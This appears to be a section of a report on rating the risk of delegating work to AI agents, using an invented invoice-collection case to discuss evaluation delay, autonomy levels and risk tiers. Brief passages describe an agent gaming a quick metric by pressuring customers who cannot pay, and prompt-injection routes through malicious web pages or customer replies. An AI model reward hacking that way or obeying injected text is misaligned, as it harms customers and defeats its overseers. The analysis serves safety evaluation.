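The rewritten instruction for version C sets a definite goal, but nobody can be certain that the agent has failed until 30 September. By then it will have had about 65 working days to write to customers, phone them and propose referrals. This evaluation delay limits how soon anyone can stop an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

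### Four durations

"How long does the task take?" can mean four different things. The table gives rough, invented figures for each.

| Action | A skilled person's working time | The agent's running time | Until the effect occurs | Until someone can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in a form that software can check | Weeks | Hours | When someone uses the theorem | Minutes |
| Send a reminder | 10 minutes | Seconds | A day or two | A day for a wrong amount; 30 working days for wording that discourages payment |
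| Move a due date in the ledger | 1 minute | Seconds | At once | When someone next compares the ledger with the original invoices |
| Refer a debt to a collector | 15 minutes | Seconds | Days | Months |

Only the last column is evaluation delay. The theorem takes by far the most work and has the shortest delay.

News about AI progress mostly concerns how long tasks take a skilled person, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses that time to measure its "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities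 are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The best models can now finish tasks that would take a person several working days.

An agent with a time horizon of several days may run for much less than that, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so repetition doesn't lengthen a task. By that reasoning, the invoice backlog is a ten-minute task done 4,000 times, even though the agent needs 40 working days to get through it.

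A rater should also avoid reading much into small differences in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

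### Rate times delay

When every action has the same fault, the number that get through before anyone can stop the agent is

uncaught actions = rate × delay.

Suppose version B's letters contain a wrong account number. Anyone who reads one can see the mistake, so if a clerk checks a few letters every evening, it reaches at most 100 × 1 = 100 customers. Now suppose the number is right but the wording leads customers to put the letter aside. The company can detect this only from the payments. If that takes 30 working days, 100 × 30 = 3,000 letters will have gone out, three quarters of the backlog.

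The calculation assumes a steady rate and a fault in every letter from the start. If only 2% of the letters are faulty, the 3,000 include just 60 faulty ones, but so few may be harder to notice, which lengthens the delay. The calculation also assumes that the sign is clear and that someone is watching for it and can stop the agent immediately. If a report shows the problem on Monday but nobody opens it until Friday, the agent processes another 400 letters. Finally, the calculation assumes that the work doesn't run out before the delay ends. With a delay of 50 days the formula gives 5,000 letters, but the agent would have finished the backlog of 4,000 after 40 days.

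The same delay is worse when the agent works faster. An agent that cleared the backlog in an afternoon would send all 4,000 letters before the first complaint arrived, so even a one-day delay would be too long.

Companies can rarely make customers pay sooner, but they can send letters more slowly. Sending 200 letters and then pausing for 30 working days limits the damage to 200 customers, but nobody chases the other 3,800 invoices for six weeks. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad letter does, which the formula leaves out because it counts only actions.

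### Dividing a task into parts that someone can check

In the earlier list of task characteristics, verifiability meant how easily and reliably someone can check a result. Results that are easy to verify often come after a short delay, as with the theorem, but version C's debt total comes late even though it is easy to read.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating only work whose result someone can verify precisely. If part of a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, they advise dividing it further until each piece suits an available test. They expect some parts to go to people instead of AI. They also accept that for short, predictable tasks of little importance, this preparation may take more effort than the task is worth.

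The company could split the invoice work into finding overdue accounts, looking up addresses, drafting reminders, sending them and recording payments. A person or a program can check each step the same day. This catches many faults early, including wrong amounts, letters to the wrong customer and reminders about bills already paid.

Even when every part passes, the whole can fail. A customer with six overdue invoices, for example, might receive six accurate, polite letters on the same morning. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for evaluating agents that serve outside clients, gives two more examples: new code may work but break something that worked before, and a student who receives a complete solution to a maths problem may not understand it. In both cases someone has to check the whole as well as the parts. For version C, that means waiting to see whether customers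 pay, and dividing the work doesn't shorten the wait.

Replacing the slow outcome with a faster measure changes the agent's task. If the company judged the agent every evening by how many customers had promised to pay, the delay would fall from 30 working days to one, but the agent could do well by pressing people with no money until they promised something. Tomašev and colleagues use the established terms "reward misspecification" for designers setting an imperfect objective and "reward hacking" for a system exploiting it. A quick measure is more useful as a warning. A sudden fall in promises would be a good reason to stop and read the letters, provided the company hasn't told the agent to raise the number. The rater should still record the delay until payment.

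Checks also depend on how good the checker is. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task or delegate it to an AI system and check the result. If the worker delegates everything, the chance of a correct result is

p = a + (1 − a) × c × w,

where a is the AI's chance of success, c is the share of its errors that the worker catches, and w is the worker's own chance of success when redoing the task. In their illustration a is 0.65 and w is 0.75. Without checking, delegation lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%. With a worker who catches half the errors, it rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 78%, and the break-even point is a worker who catches about 38%. Because checking takes effort, the model also predicts that people who are poor at it may rationally delegate and check little or not at all, even when that is bad for their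 employer.

The model leaves out the delay between doing a task and finding an error in it. In the model, a worker who finds an error just redoes the task, which is realistic for a draft but not for a letter that a customer read six weeks ago.

### Evidence from checkable and hard-to-score work

AI developers have trouble with slow feedback too. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the method is harder to use when nobody can clearly define success or quickly tell whether an attempt worked, such as when choosing what to research next.

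METR's November report includes a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are getting better at this kind of work as well. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while a year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar". It is hard to say how fast they are improving, since there are few such tasks. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, even for the tasks with checkable answers.

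Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives some of the figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). People can usually test such code fairly quickly, so slow or vague feedback probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

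In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He thinks that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is much less certain because Naam compares an extrapolation with company data on different tasks, some of which may have been impossible.

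Most published scores come from tasks that can be evaluated almost immediately, so the company has the least evidence about a model on the tasks where it would take longest to notice a mistake. A long time horizon is no reason to lower a task's delay rating.

### When the outcomes arrive at different times

A payment reminder can lead to a complaint in two days, a payment in 30 days and the loss of a customer in six months. Averaging these delays would produce a number that describes none of them. It seems better to list each outcome with its delay, pick out the outcomes that would make the company stop or change the work, and rate the task by the longest delay among them. A fall in payments would count, for example, but a slightly clumsy sentence wouldn't.

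Even when the payments are in, the company may not know what caused them. Customers pay because of the season, their own cash or a call from a salesperson. One remedy is to send half the customers the old wording and half the new. Suppose that 30% pay within 30 working days after the old letter and 25% after the new one. The usual formula for comparing two shares, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, gives

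n ≈ 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

letters of each kind. At 50 of each a day, sending them takes 25 working days, and the last customers then need 30 more to pay. The answer arrives on day 55, when the agent has been finished with the backlog for three weeks. If the new wording halved payments to 15%, about 120 letters of each kind would be enough, and the company would know after 33 days. So the delay depends partly on how bad the fault is, which the rater can't know beforehand. A reasonable approach is to pick the smallest fault the company would want to catch and calculate the delay for that.

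Version C is harder to judge because the agent chooses its own mix of letters, calls and referrals and produces one total per quarter. In the *DelegateEval* proposal, Li and colleagues want evaluators to separate the model's contribution from those of human helpers, the service platform and the expertise of the person the agent represents, but they have not yet tested a way to do this.

Some outcomes never become visible. The company will learn whether a customer with an extension pays, but not whether a customer it refused would have paid if given more time. A customer who buys elsewhere may leave no sign that a phone call was the reason. The rater should write "never" for such outcomes and treat it as the longest delay.

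### The delay in each version

Evaluation delay is low if someone can judge every important outcome before it takes effect or within one working day, medium if that takes up to 30 working days, and high if it takes longer or never becomes possible. The figures below assume that version B's agent grants 20 extensions a day, each for 30 working days.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
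| Quickest useful check | The clerk reads each draft | Someone reads a few letters every evening | Someone compares the ledger with the bank account every day |
| Slowest outcome that matters | Errors in the drafts | Whether customers pay after the letter or the extension | Whether the debt fell because customers paid, and whether they stay |
| Delay | Same day | 30 working days | The end of the quarter or later; "never" for some lost customers |
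| Actions by then | 100 drafts | 3,000 letters and 600 extensions | Up to 6,500 letters and calls |
| Rating | Low | Medium | High |

Version A's rating covers only what the clerk can see by reading the letters. Wording that discourages payment takes as long to show up in version A as in version B, so a manager who would change the letters because of it should rate version A medium.

In version B, the extensions deserve more attention than the letters. 600 extensions of up to $500 each defer as much as $300,000 before the first one falls due. Granting only five a day for the first 30 working days would cut that to $75,000, though some customers who need more time would have to wait for an extension.

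The daily comparison with the bank account is worth doing because it would expose a false fall in version C's debt within a day. The rating stays at high, though, because the comparison can't show whether a referral was a mistake. That may take months to emerge, so the company could limit the agent to a handful of referrals until it has seen how the first ones turn out.

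## Assigning an autonomy level

Engineers have given machines numbered levels of autonomy since the 1970s, and researchers now do the same for AI agents. The scales rank different things, so a rater has to record which scale a level comes from and which part of the task it describes.

### From undersea robots to AI agents

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) describes ten ways to divide work between a human and a computer, ordered by how much the computer decides. At level 1, the human makes every decision and carries it out. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests actions, acts if the human approves, or acts and then reports back. At level 10, it acts on its own and informs the human only if it decides to.

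*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. In version A of the invoice work, the agent looks up the invoices and writes the letters almost unaided, but the clerk sends them all. A single number for the whole task wouldn't show that difference. In the model, the consequences of a bad decision are a separate consideration in choosing a level, so a high level doesn't by itself mean the system is dangerous.

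The best-known autonomy scale is probably the one for cars, from the engineering standards body SAE International. As Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, the scale runs from 0 to 5. The car only assists the driver at levels 1 and 2, and drives itself from level 3. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, at level 4 the car handles its own failures, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere. The levels therefore depend first on who drives, then on who takes over when something fails, and then on where the car can drive. This works for cars because the task is always driving, but AI agents have no such common task.

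In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed autonomy levels named for the AI's role in its work with a person: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. Feng and colleagues' 2025 scale names the user's role instead. "Consultant" therefore means the AI on one scale and the person on the other, which is easy to mix up when comparing ratings.

### Five roles for the user

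Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an example in which only the division of work between the user and the agent changes. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user asks for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level and user role | How the work gets done | Controls the agent must have | Examples from June 2025 |
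|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | The user manages the plan; the agent acts only when invoked or approved | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Both edit the plan and share out the work; the user can change or take over anything | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
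| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user about sources and direction | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond approving or refusing | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4, approver | The agent asks only for passwords, help with obstacles and sign-off on important steps | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions the user can set for them | Devin, Manus |
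| L5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

They consider L1 well suited to high-stakes expert work and L4 to tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in a closed environment and for work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

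Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple work. A rater should therefore base the level on how the company has set up the task, not on how good the model is. But capability still limits the choice. An L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem.

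Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents. If a second agent approved the extensions above $500 in version B, the first would still be at L4, even though no person would see any extension. A rater should therefore record whether the approver is a person.

### Certificates and tests

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model and set of tools in a given environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment would require a renewal, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

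Other agents and their developers could read the certificate too. Feng and colleagues expect this to help people combine agents, since a team of only L1 agents would wait for orders and a team of L5 agents might hardly communicate.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The tester chooses a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If the agent passes, it is at L5. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The least help the agent needed to pass determines its level.

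This test doesn't fit well with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent that completes 75% of tasks alone and 90% with approvals would be at L5 with a pass mark of 70% but at L4 with a pass mark of 85%, with no change to its design. The test is better at showing how much supervision an agent needs than how much it gets. A poor agent might need a lot of help to pass, and so get a low level, even if a company runs it unsupervised.

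### Reading the level from the code

Cihon and colleagues read the program that connects the language model to its tools and its user, and score it without running the agent. They score two attributes of impact (actions and environment) and three of oversight. Three researchers tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. The numbers in brackets show how many applications got each score.

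| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment | A sealed-off container with further limits (1) | A container that protects the host computer (2) | Access to the host computer and the internet (7) |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps (2) | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds (5) | No limit (3) |
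| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop, or a mixture (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

The first two rows measure reach, which Feng and colleagues don't treat as part of autonomy. A rater who has already listed the action channels should use only this method's three oversight rows, because the first two would count the same access twice.

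Some scores come directly from a setting, such as AutoGen's "human_input_mode", which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Inspecting such settings takes little effort, carries no risk that the agent will do harm during the test, and can happen before anyone uses the product. It could also show how much the scores depend on whoever writes the framework, since developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, though Composio consistently switched off the default container.

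But settings can be misleading. An agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. In an application called Dream Team, one sub-agent involves a human, while the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Inspection also doesn't reveal how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations, how it adjusts to its user, or how its actions change its surroundings over time. For version B, a reader of the code could tell that an extension above $500 waits for approval, but not whether the clerk reads the request.

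The researchers agreed fairly well overall (Fleiss' kappa 0.64). They agreed most on orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), and least on actions (0.30), partly because developers can add tools of their own that are hard to spot. The figure for actions may also understate how well they agreed. When eight of ten applications belong in one category, raters would often agree by chance, so even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. None of these figures is precise, because they are based on only ten applications.

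### The levels of agents on the market

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the five user roles to 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. K. J. Kevin Feng also co-wrote the scale. The researchers used public documents, demonstrations and, where possible, their own user accounts, but did not test how the agents behaved. A second researcher reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37. This review is a good check for errors, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than if two people had rated each agent separately.

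Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents at L4 to L5. Agents built on business platforms had two ratings. They were at L1 or L2 while a customer set them up with some help from the AI, and often at L3 to L5 once deployed, when an event such as a new email could start them without anyone involved.

A single product could also span several levels. Claude Code ranged from L1 to L4, because it works much like a chatbot in planning mode but can take many steps without the user's review when automatic approval is on. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such products may not foresee which requests will lead to actions with real consequences.

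The index can't show how autonomous AI agents are in general. It included only products that reached at least L2 and rated platforms by the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. It also describes what products allow rather than how people use them, and Anthropic's data on approvals show that people use the same product quite differently as they gain experience.

Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they can run on their own. One of the four, HubSpot's Breeze, reaches L5, the level at which Feng and colleagues' framework requires an emergency off switch. Breeze may have a switch that isn't in the public documents, but a company should find out before it lets such an agent write to customers.

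### The case against a single level

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US military abandon levels of autonomy, which it had spent years on. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of these levels and concluded that the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The armed services were also spending a lot of time and money on competing definitions. In the board's view, plans built around levels had led to brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed.

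The board also complained that levels imply a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a system performs several functions at once, and people may control some more closely than others. A drone might follow its planned route by itself while a person directs the camera, which puts it at two levels at the same time.

The board wanted designers to state which functions belong to the human and which to the computer, instead of assigning a level. Designers would consider whom the automation serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how the division of functions changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. They would also weigh trade-offs, such as between doing very well in expected conditions and coping better with surprises.

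The Defense Science Board was advising on the design of military systems, and it thought the military was using too little autonomy. Its findings about brittle designs are therefore little evidence of whether levels help in rating an office task. Its point that a system can operate at several levels at once does apply to office tasks. Version B's agent sends reminders without anyone's approval while it waits for a clerk to approve a large extension.

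*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) makes the autonomy level depend on the task, the context and how people and agents work together. It separates four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start a new task, and to change who takes part or how the work flows. Supervision is separate, since an agent with a given authority may or may not need a person to approve what it does.

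Hasan and colleagues then put the four kinds of authority back into a single scale:

- AL0 and AL1 have none of them, though an AL1 agent can make suggestions.
- AL2 can carry out assigned tasks.
- AL3 can also break tasks into parts and start new ones within its assigned work.
- AL4 has all four.

The four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, but this scale covers only four. For example, an agent that notices an unpaid invoice and follows a fixed script can start work but can't divide it up, so it fits none of the levels. The four questions are therefore more useful to a rater than the scale. The questions still need testing, because Hasan and colleagues have illustrated them with only one existing tool and haven't checked whether people can apply them consistently.

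The level can also differ between users. A clerk who approves every request without reading it is in effect an observer, even if the agent is rated L4.

Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have had a related dispute about levels of automation. David Kaber questioned how useful levels are to designers, and Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach he had helped to create and argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. The dispute is largely about experiments on what happens when automation fails.

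### Why people still use levels

A single level is easy to communicate. Feng and colleagues want auditors and other developers to be able to learn from a certificate how independently an agent may act, without studying its design. Cihon and colleagues also expect measures of autonomy to help determine who is accountable when something goes wrong. A regulator could write a one-sentence rule requiring outside testing for every agent above L3, while a rule based on ten separate factors would be much harder to write and follow. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, refers only to degrees of independence from human involvement.

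A rule based on one level is also easy to satisfy without making an agent much safer. Feng and colleagues describe an L5 agent that earns money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. A safety test that checks only whether an agent can earn money unaided would flag the L5 agent but not the L4 agent, although they carry similar risks. A company could likewise get around a limit of L4 by adding an approval button that someone always presses.

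Keeping the level as a short label seems reasonable, as long as the rater attaches it to a particular action and records who can stop that action. Even then, the label describes only how independently the agent works.

### Two tasks at the same level

Staufer and colleagues rate Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, at L4 to L5, and HubSpot's Breeze at L5 when it runs automatically. Comet works on the open web, where a malicious page can contain instructions for the agent. Security researchers found such attacks in 2025, as well as ways to extract data from services connected to Comet. Breeze mainly works with a company's own databases and tools, which limits its effect on outsiders.

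Two invented tasks from the invoice department illustrate the difference. In both, the agent runs every night, nobody approves anything, and the manager can only read the log or switch the agent off.

| | Label the invoices | Refer the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Mark each unpaid invoice with the number of days it is overdue | Refer every invoice more than 90 days overdue to the collector |
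| Autonomy level | L5 | L5 |
| Action channels | One field in an internal list | An outside company |
| Directness | High | High |
| Reversibility | R1, if the list keeps the old labels | R4 |
| Underspecification | Low | Low |
| Evaluation delay | Same day | Months |

Suppose both agents make the same mistake and count the days from the invoice date instead of the due date. The first produces a list of wrong numbers that someone can recalculate in the morning. The second tells a collector about customers who aren't yet 90 days late, and some may be good customers who had agreed to pay in instalments.

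### The invoice agents on two scales

For each action on the list, the rater can note who can start it, who can stop it before it takes effect, and who can change the plan. In the table, autonomy is low at L1 or L2, medium at L3 or L4, and high at L5.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans the work | The company, in advance | The company, in advance | The agent |
| What people can do | Edit, send or discard each draft | Approve or refuse extensions above $500 | Watch and switch the agent off |
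| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L1 | L4; L5 for the reminders alone | L5 |
| Agent's authority (Hasan and colleagues) | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 or AL4 |
| Rating | Low | Medium | High |

Version A has one feature of L2, since the clerk can freely change the agent's work. But the clerk and the agent don't plan together or hand control back and forth, so L1 fits better. The agent's authority depends on where the task ends. If the task is to remind customers, the agent only prepares material for the clerk and is at AL1. If the task is to write a draft, the agent completes it and is at AL2.

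The two scales differ most on version B, because the agent works largely unsupervised but carries out a plan that someone else made. The L4 label could also falsely reassure readers that a person approves the consequential actions, when nobody approves the reminders, which are the irreversible ones.

Version C's agent decides what to do and when, so it is at least AL3. Whether it reaches AL4 depends on whether bringing in a collector counts as changing who takes part in the work. The rewritten instruction, which requires approval for discounts and referrals, lowers the user-role level to L4 and the rating to medium, the same as version B's. The agent would still make its own plan and start its own calls, so it would stay at AL3. The L4 label doesn't show that difference, and neither does the directness rating, which only records who approves an action.

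## Combining the ratings into a score or a risk tier

The manager now has a set of ratings for each version of the invoice work and has to use them to choose safeguards. Many organisations do this with risk tiers, classes such as low, medium and high that determine which controls a task gets.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness of impact | Low | Medium | High |
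| Highest reversibility class | R1 | R4 | R4 |
| Underspecification | Low | Medium | High |
| Evaluation delay | Low | Medium | High |
| Autonomy | Low | Medium | High |

The company can order these three versions without a formula because version C rates at least as high as version B on every row, and version B rates higher than version A. Combining the ratings is harder when one task rates higher than another on one dimension and lower on a different one, or when the company has to decide where a tier begins.

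### Why adding the ratings is unsafe

The nightly job that refers every debt more than 90 days overdue to a collector has low underspecification, because its instruction defines exactly which debts to refer, but its evaluation delay is high. Version B is medium on both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, each task's ratings add up to 4, but other numbers can give one task a higher total than the other.

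| Low, medium, high | Refer the debts (high, low) | Version B (medium, medium) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Refer the debts |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Version B |

An ordinal scale only puts low below medium and medium below high, and all three sets of numbers keep that order. The ranking therefore comes from the choice of numbers, not from the tasks. Averaging and multiplying have the same problem. When the ratings are multiplied, the two tasks score 3 and 4 with the usual numbers, but 5 and 4 when the top step counts as 5. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with the usual ways of rating risk.

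Some ways of combining ratings don't depend on the numbers assigned to them. The manager can compare two tasks dimension by dimension, take the highest rating, or count how many ratings are high. The last two methods still assume that "high" is about equally serious on every dimension, which someone has to justify.

### IMDA's factors and the Dayos tiers

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists five factors under each, but it gives no formula for combining them. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can do damage through those systems and can receive malicious instructions from them. The last three columns below apply the factors to the invoice work.

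| Factor | Affects | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in this use | Impact | Some, as a clerk corrects the drafts | Little | Little |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Customers' debts | Customers' debts | Customers' debts |
| Access to external systems | Impact | None | Mail | Mail, phone, collector |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads and drafts | Sends letters, grants extensions | Also phones, refers debts and edits the ledger |
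| Reversibility | Impact | Easy to reverse | Letters are irreversible | Letters, calls and referrals are irreversible |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Set procedure | Set procedure | Makes its own plan |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Low | Low | High |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | None | Customers' replies | Customers' replies and calls |
| Outside supplier or operator | Likelihood | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
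| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent | One agent | One agent |

Version A rates low on both impact and likelihood, and version C rates high on both. Rating version B takes judgement. Its procedure is simple, but a customer's reply could contain text designed to make the agent grant an extension, so medium seems right for both. IMDA says its list is not exhaustive, so the manager can add evaluation delay to it.

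IMDA suggests that a person approve irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments. Version B sends 100 letters a day without approval, so the company would need a good reason to allow it. After choosing its safeguards, the company has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and IMDA sets no threshold for that.

Dayos, for example, used its scores for severity, reversibility and ease of human review to sort its IT requests into three tiers.

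| Tier | Share of requests | Description | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between programs | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
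| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

These descriptions work as long as severe mistakes are also the ones that are hard to undo. A reminder letter doesn't fit, because it can't be taken back but a mistake in one may cost only $5 to put right with an apology. It isn't clear from IMDA's account where Dayos would put such a letter. The line between the tiers is also unclear in places. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, but granting access usually means changing permissions. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, while Waghmare and Sufi put password changes in R3. The stricter class makes sense if the agent might reset a password for an impostor, since the impostor will still have seen private information after the old password is restored.

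Dayos sorted types of request instead of giving its agent a single tier, and the invoice company could do the same with types of action. Drafts and balance lookups could go in tier 1, extensions and letters about disputed invoices in tier 2, and referrals and due-date changes in tier 3. The company would still have to decide about ordinary reminders, but it wouldn't have to either allow or forbid all of version C.

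### Risk matrices

A manager might combine a likelihood rating and an impact rating in a risk matrix, a grid with a tier in each cell. A review in JPT, an oil industry magazine, covered 30 papers that recommend and demonstrate these matrices as best practice. It lists several known flaws in the matrices, including range compression, where very different risks get the same rating, and centering bias, where raters avoid the ends of a scale.

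In the best-known critique of risk matrices, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly less than 10%. He also proved that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk, a result discussed on the blog Eight to Late (2009). If likelihood tends to fall as impact rises, using a matrix can be worse than ranking risks at random.

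Suppose mistakes cost up to $1,000, and a company splits likelihood at 50% and cost at $500. A risk is low if both likelihood and cost are in the lower half, medium if only one is in the upper half, and high if both are in the upper half.

| Mistake | Likelihood | Cost | Expected loss | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording | 65% | $100 | $65 | Medium |
| Wrong customer | 38% | $370 | $141 | Low |

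The matrix puts the smaller risk in the higher tier. Suppose all the company's risks follow the same pattern, with likelihood plus cost in thousands of dollars equal to 0.75. Every medium risk then has an expected loss below $125, and every low risk has one of at least $125. Whenever the matrix puts two risks in different tiers, it ranks them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Real risks won't follow this pattern exactly, but large mistakes are often rarer than small ones.

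Krisper concludes that organisations should abandon risk matrices and use fully quantitative methods. That is good advice when the numbers exist. A company that has never used an agent to chase debts doesn't know how often the agent will write to the wrong customer. Without a tier, the company may rely on one manager's impression. To assign a rough tier, the manager at least has to answer the same questions about every task and leave a record that others can challenge. The tiers also don't have to rank every pair of tasks correctly. Dayos, for example, mainly needed to separate password resets from releases to live systems.

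The evidence for this defence is thin. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, describes a redesigned matrix whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. The UK government used this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used the matrix correctly answered 11 of 18 questions comparing risks. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would give about nine. The test covered only reading a finished matrix, so it is little evidence of whether companies that fill one in make better decisions than companies with no method. Rough tiers seem reasonable for separating clear cases but not for settling close ones.

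### ARC and the highest score

ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, scores an agent system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages the scores. It also takes the autonomy level from Feng and colleagues' five user roles. The tier follows from these rules:

- A system is low risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level L3 or L4 also makes a borderline system medium.
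- It is high risk if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5.

The average never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps separate medium from low risk. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one dimension to score 2 or 3, which already makes the system medium or high risk. Under their rules, only the highest score and the autonomy level determine the tier.

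The average can be misleading. In the framework's illustrative profiles, agents that use outside tools average 2.08, while physical agents, which include driverless cars and surgical robots, average only 1.92. A rule based on the highest score doesn't depend on how far apart the steps are, so it avoids the problem with adding ordinal ratings.

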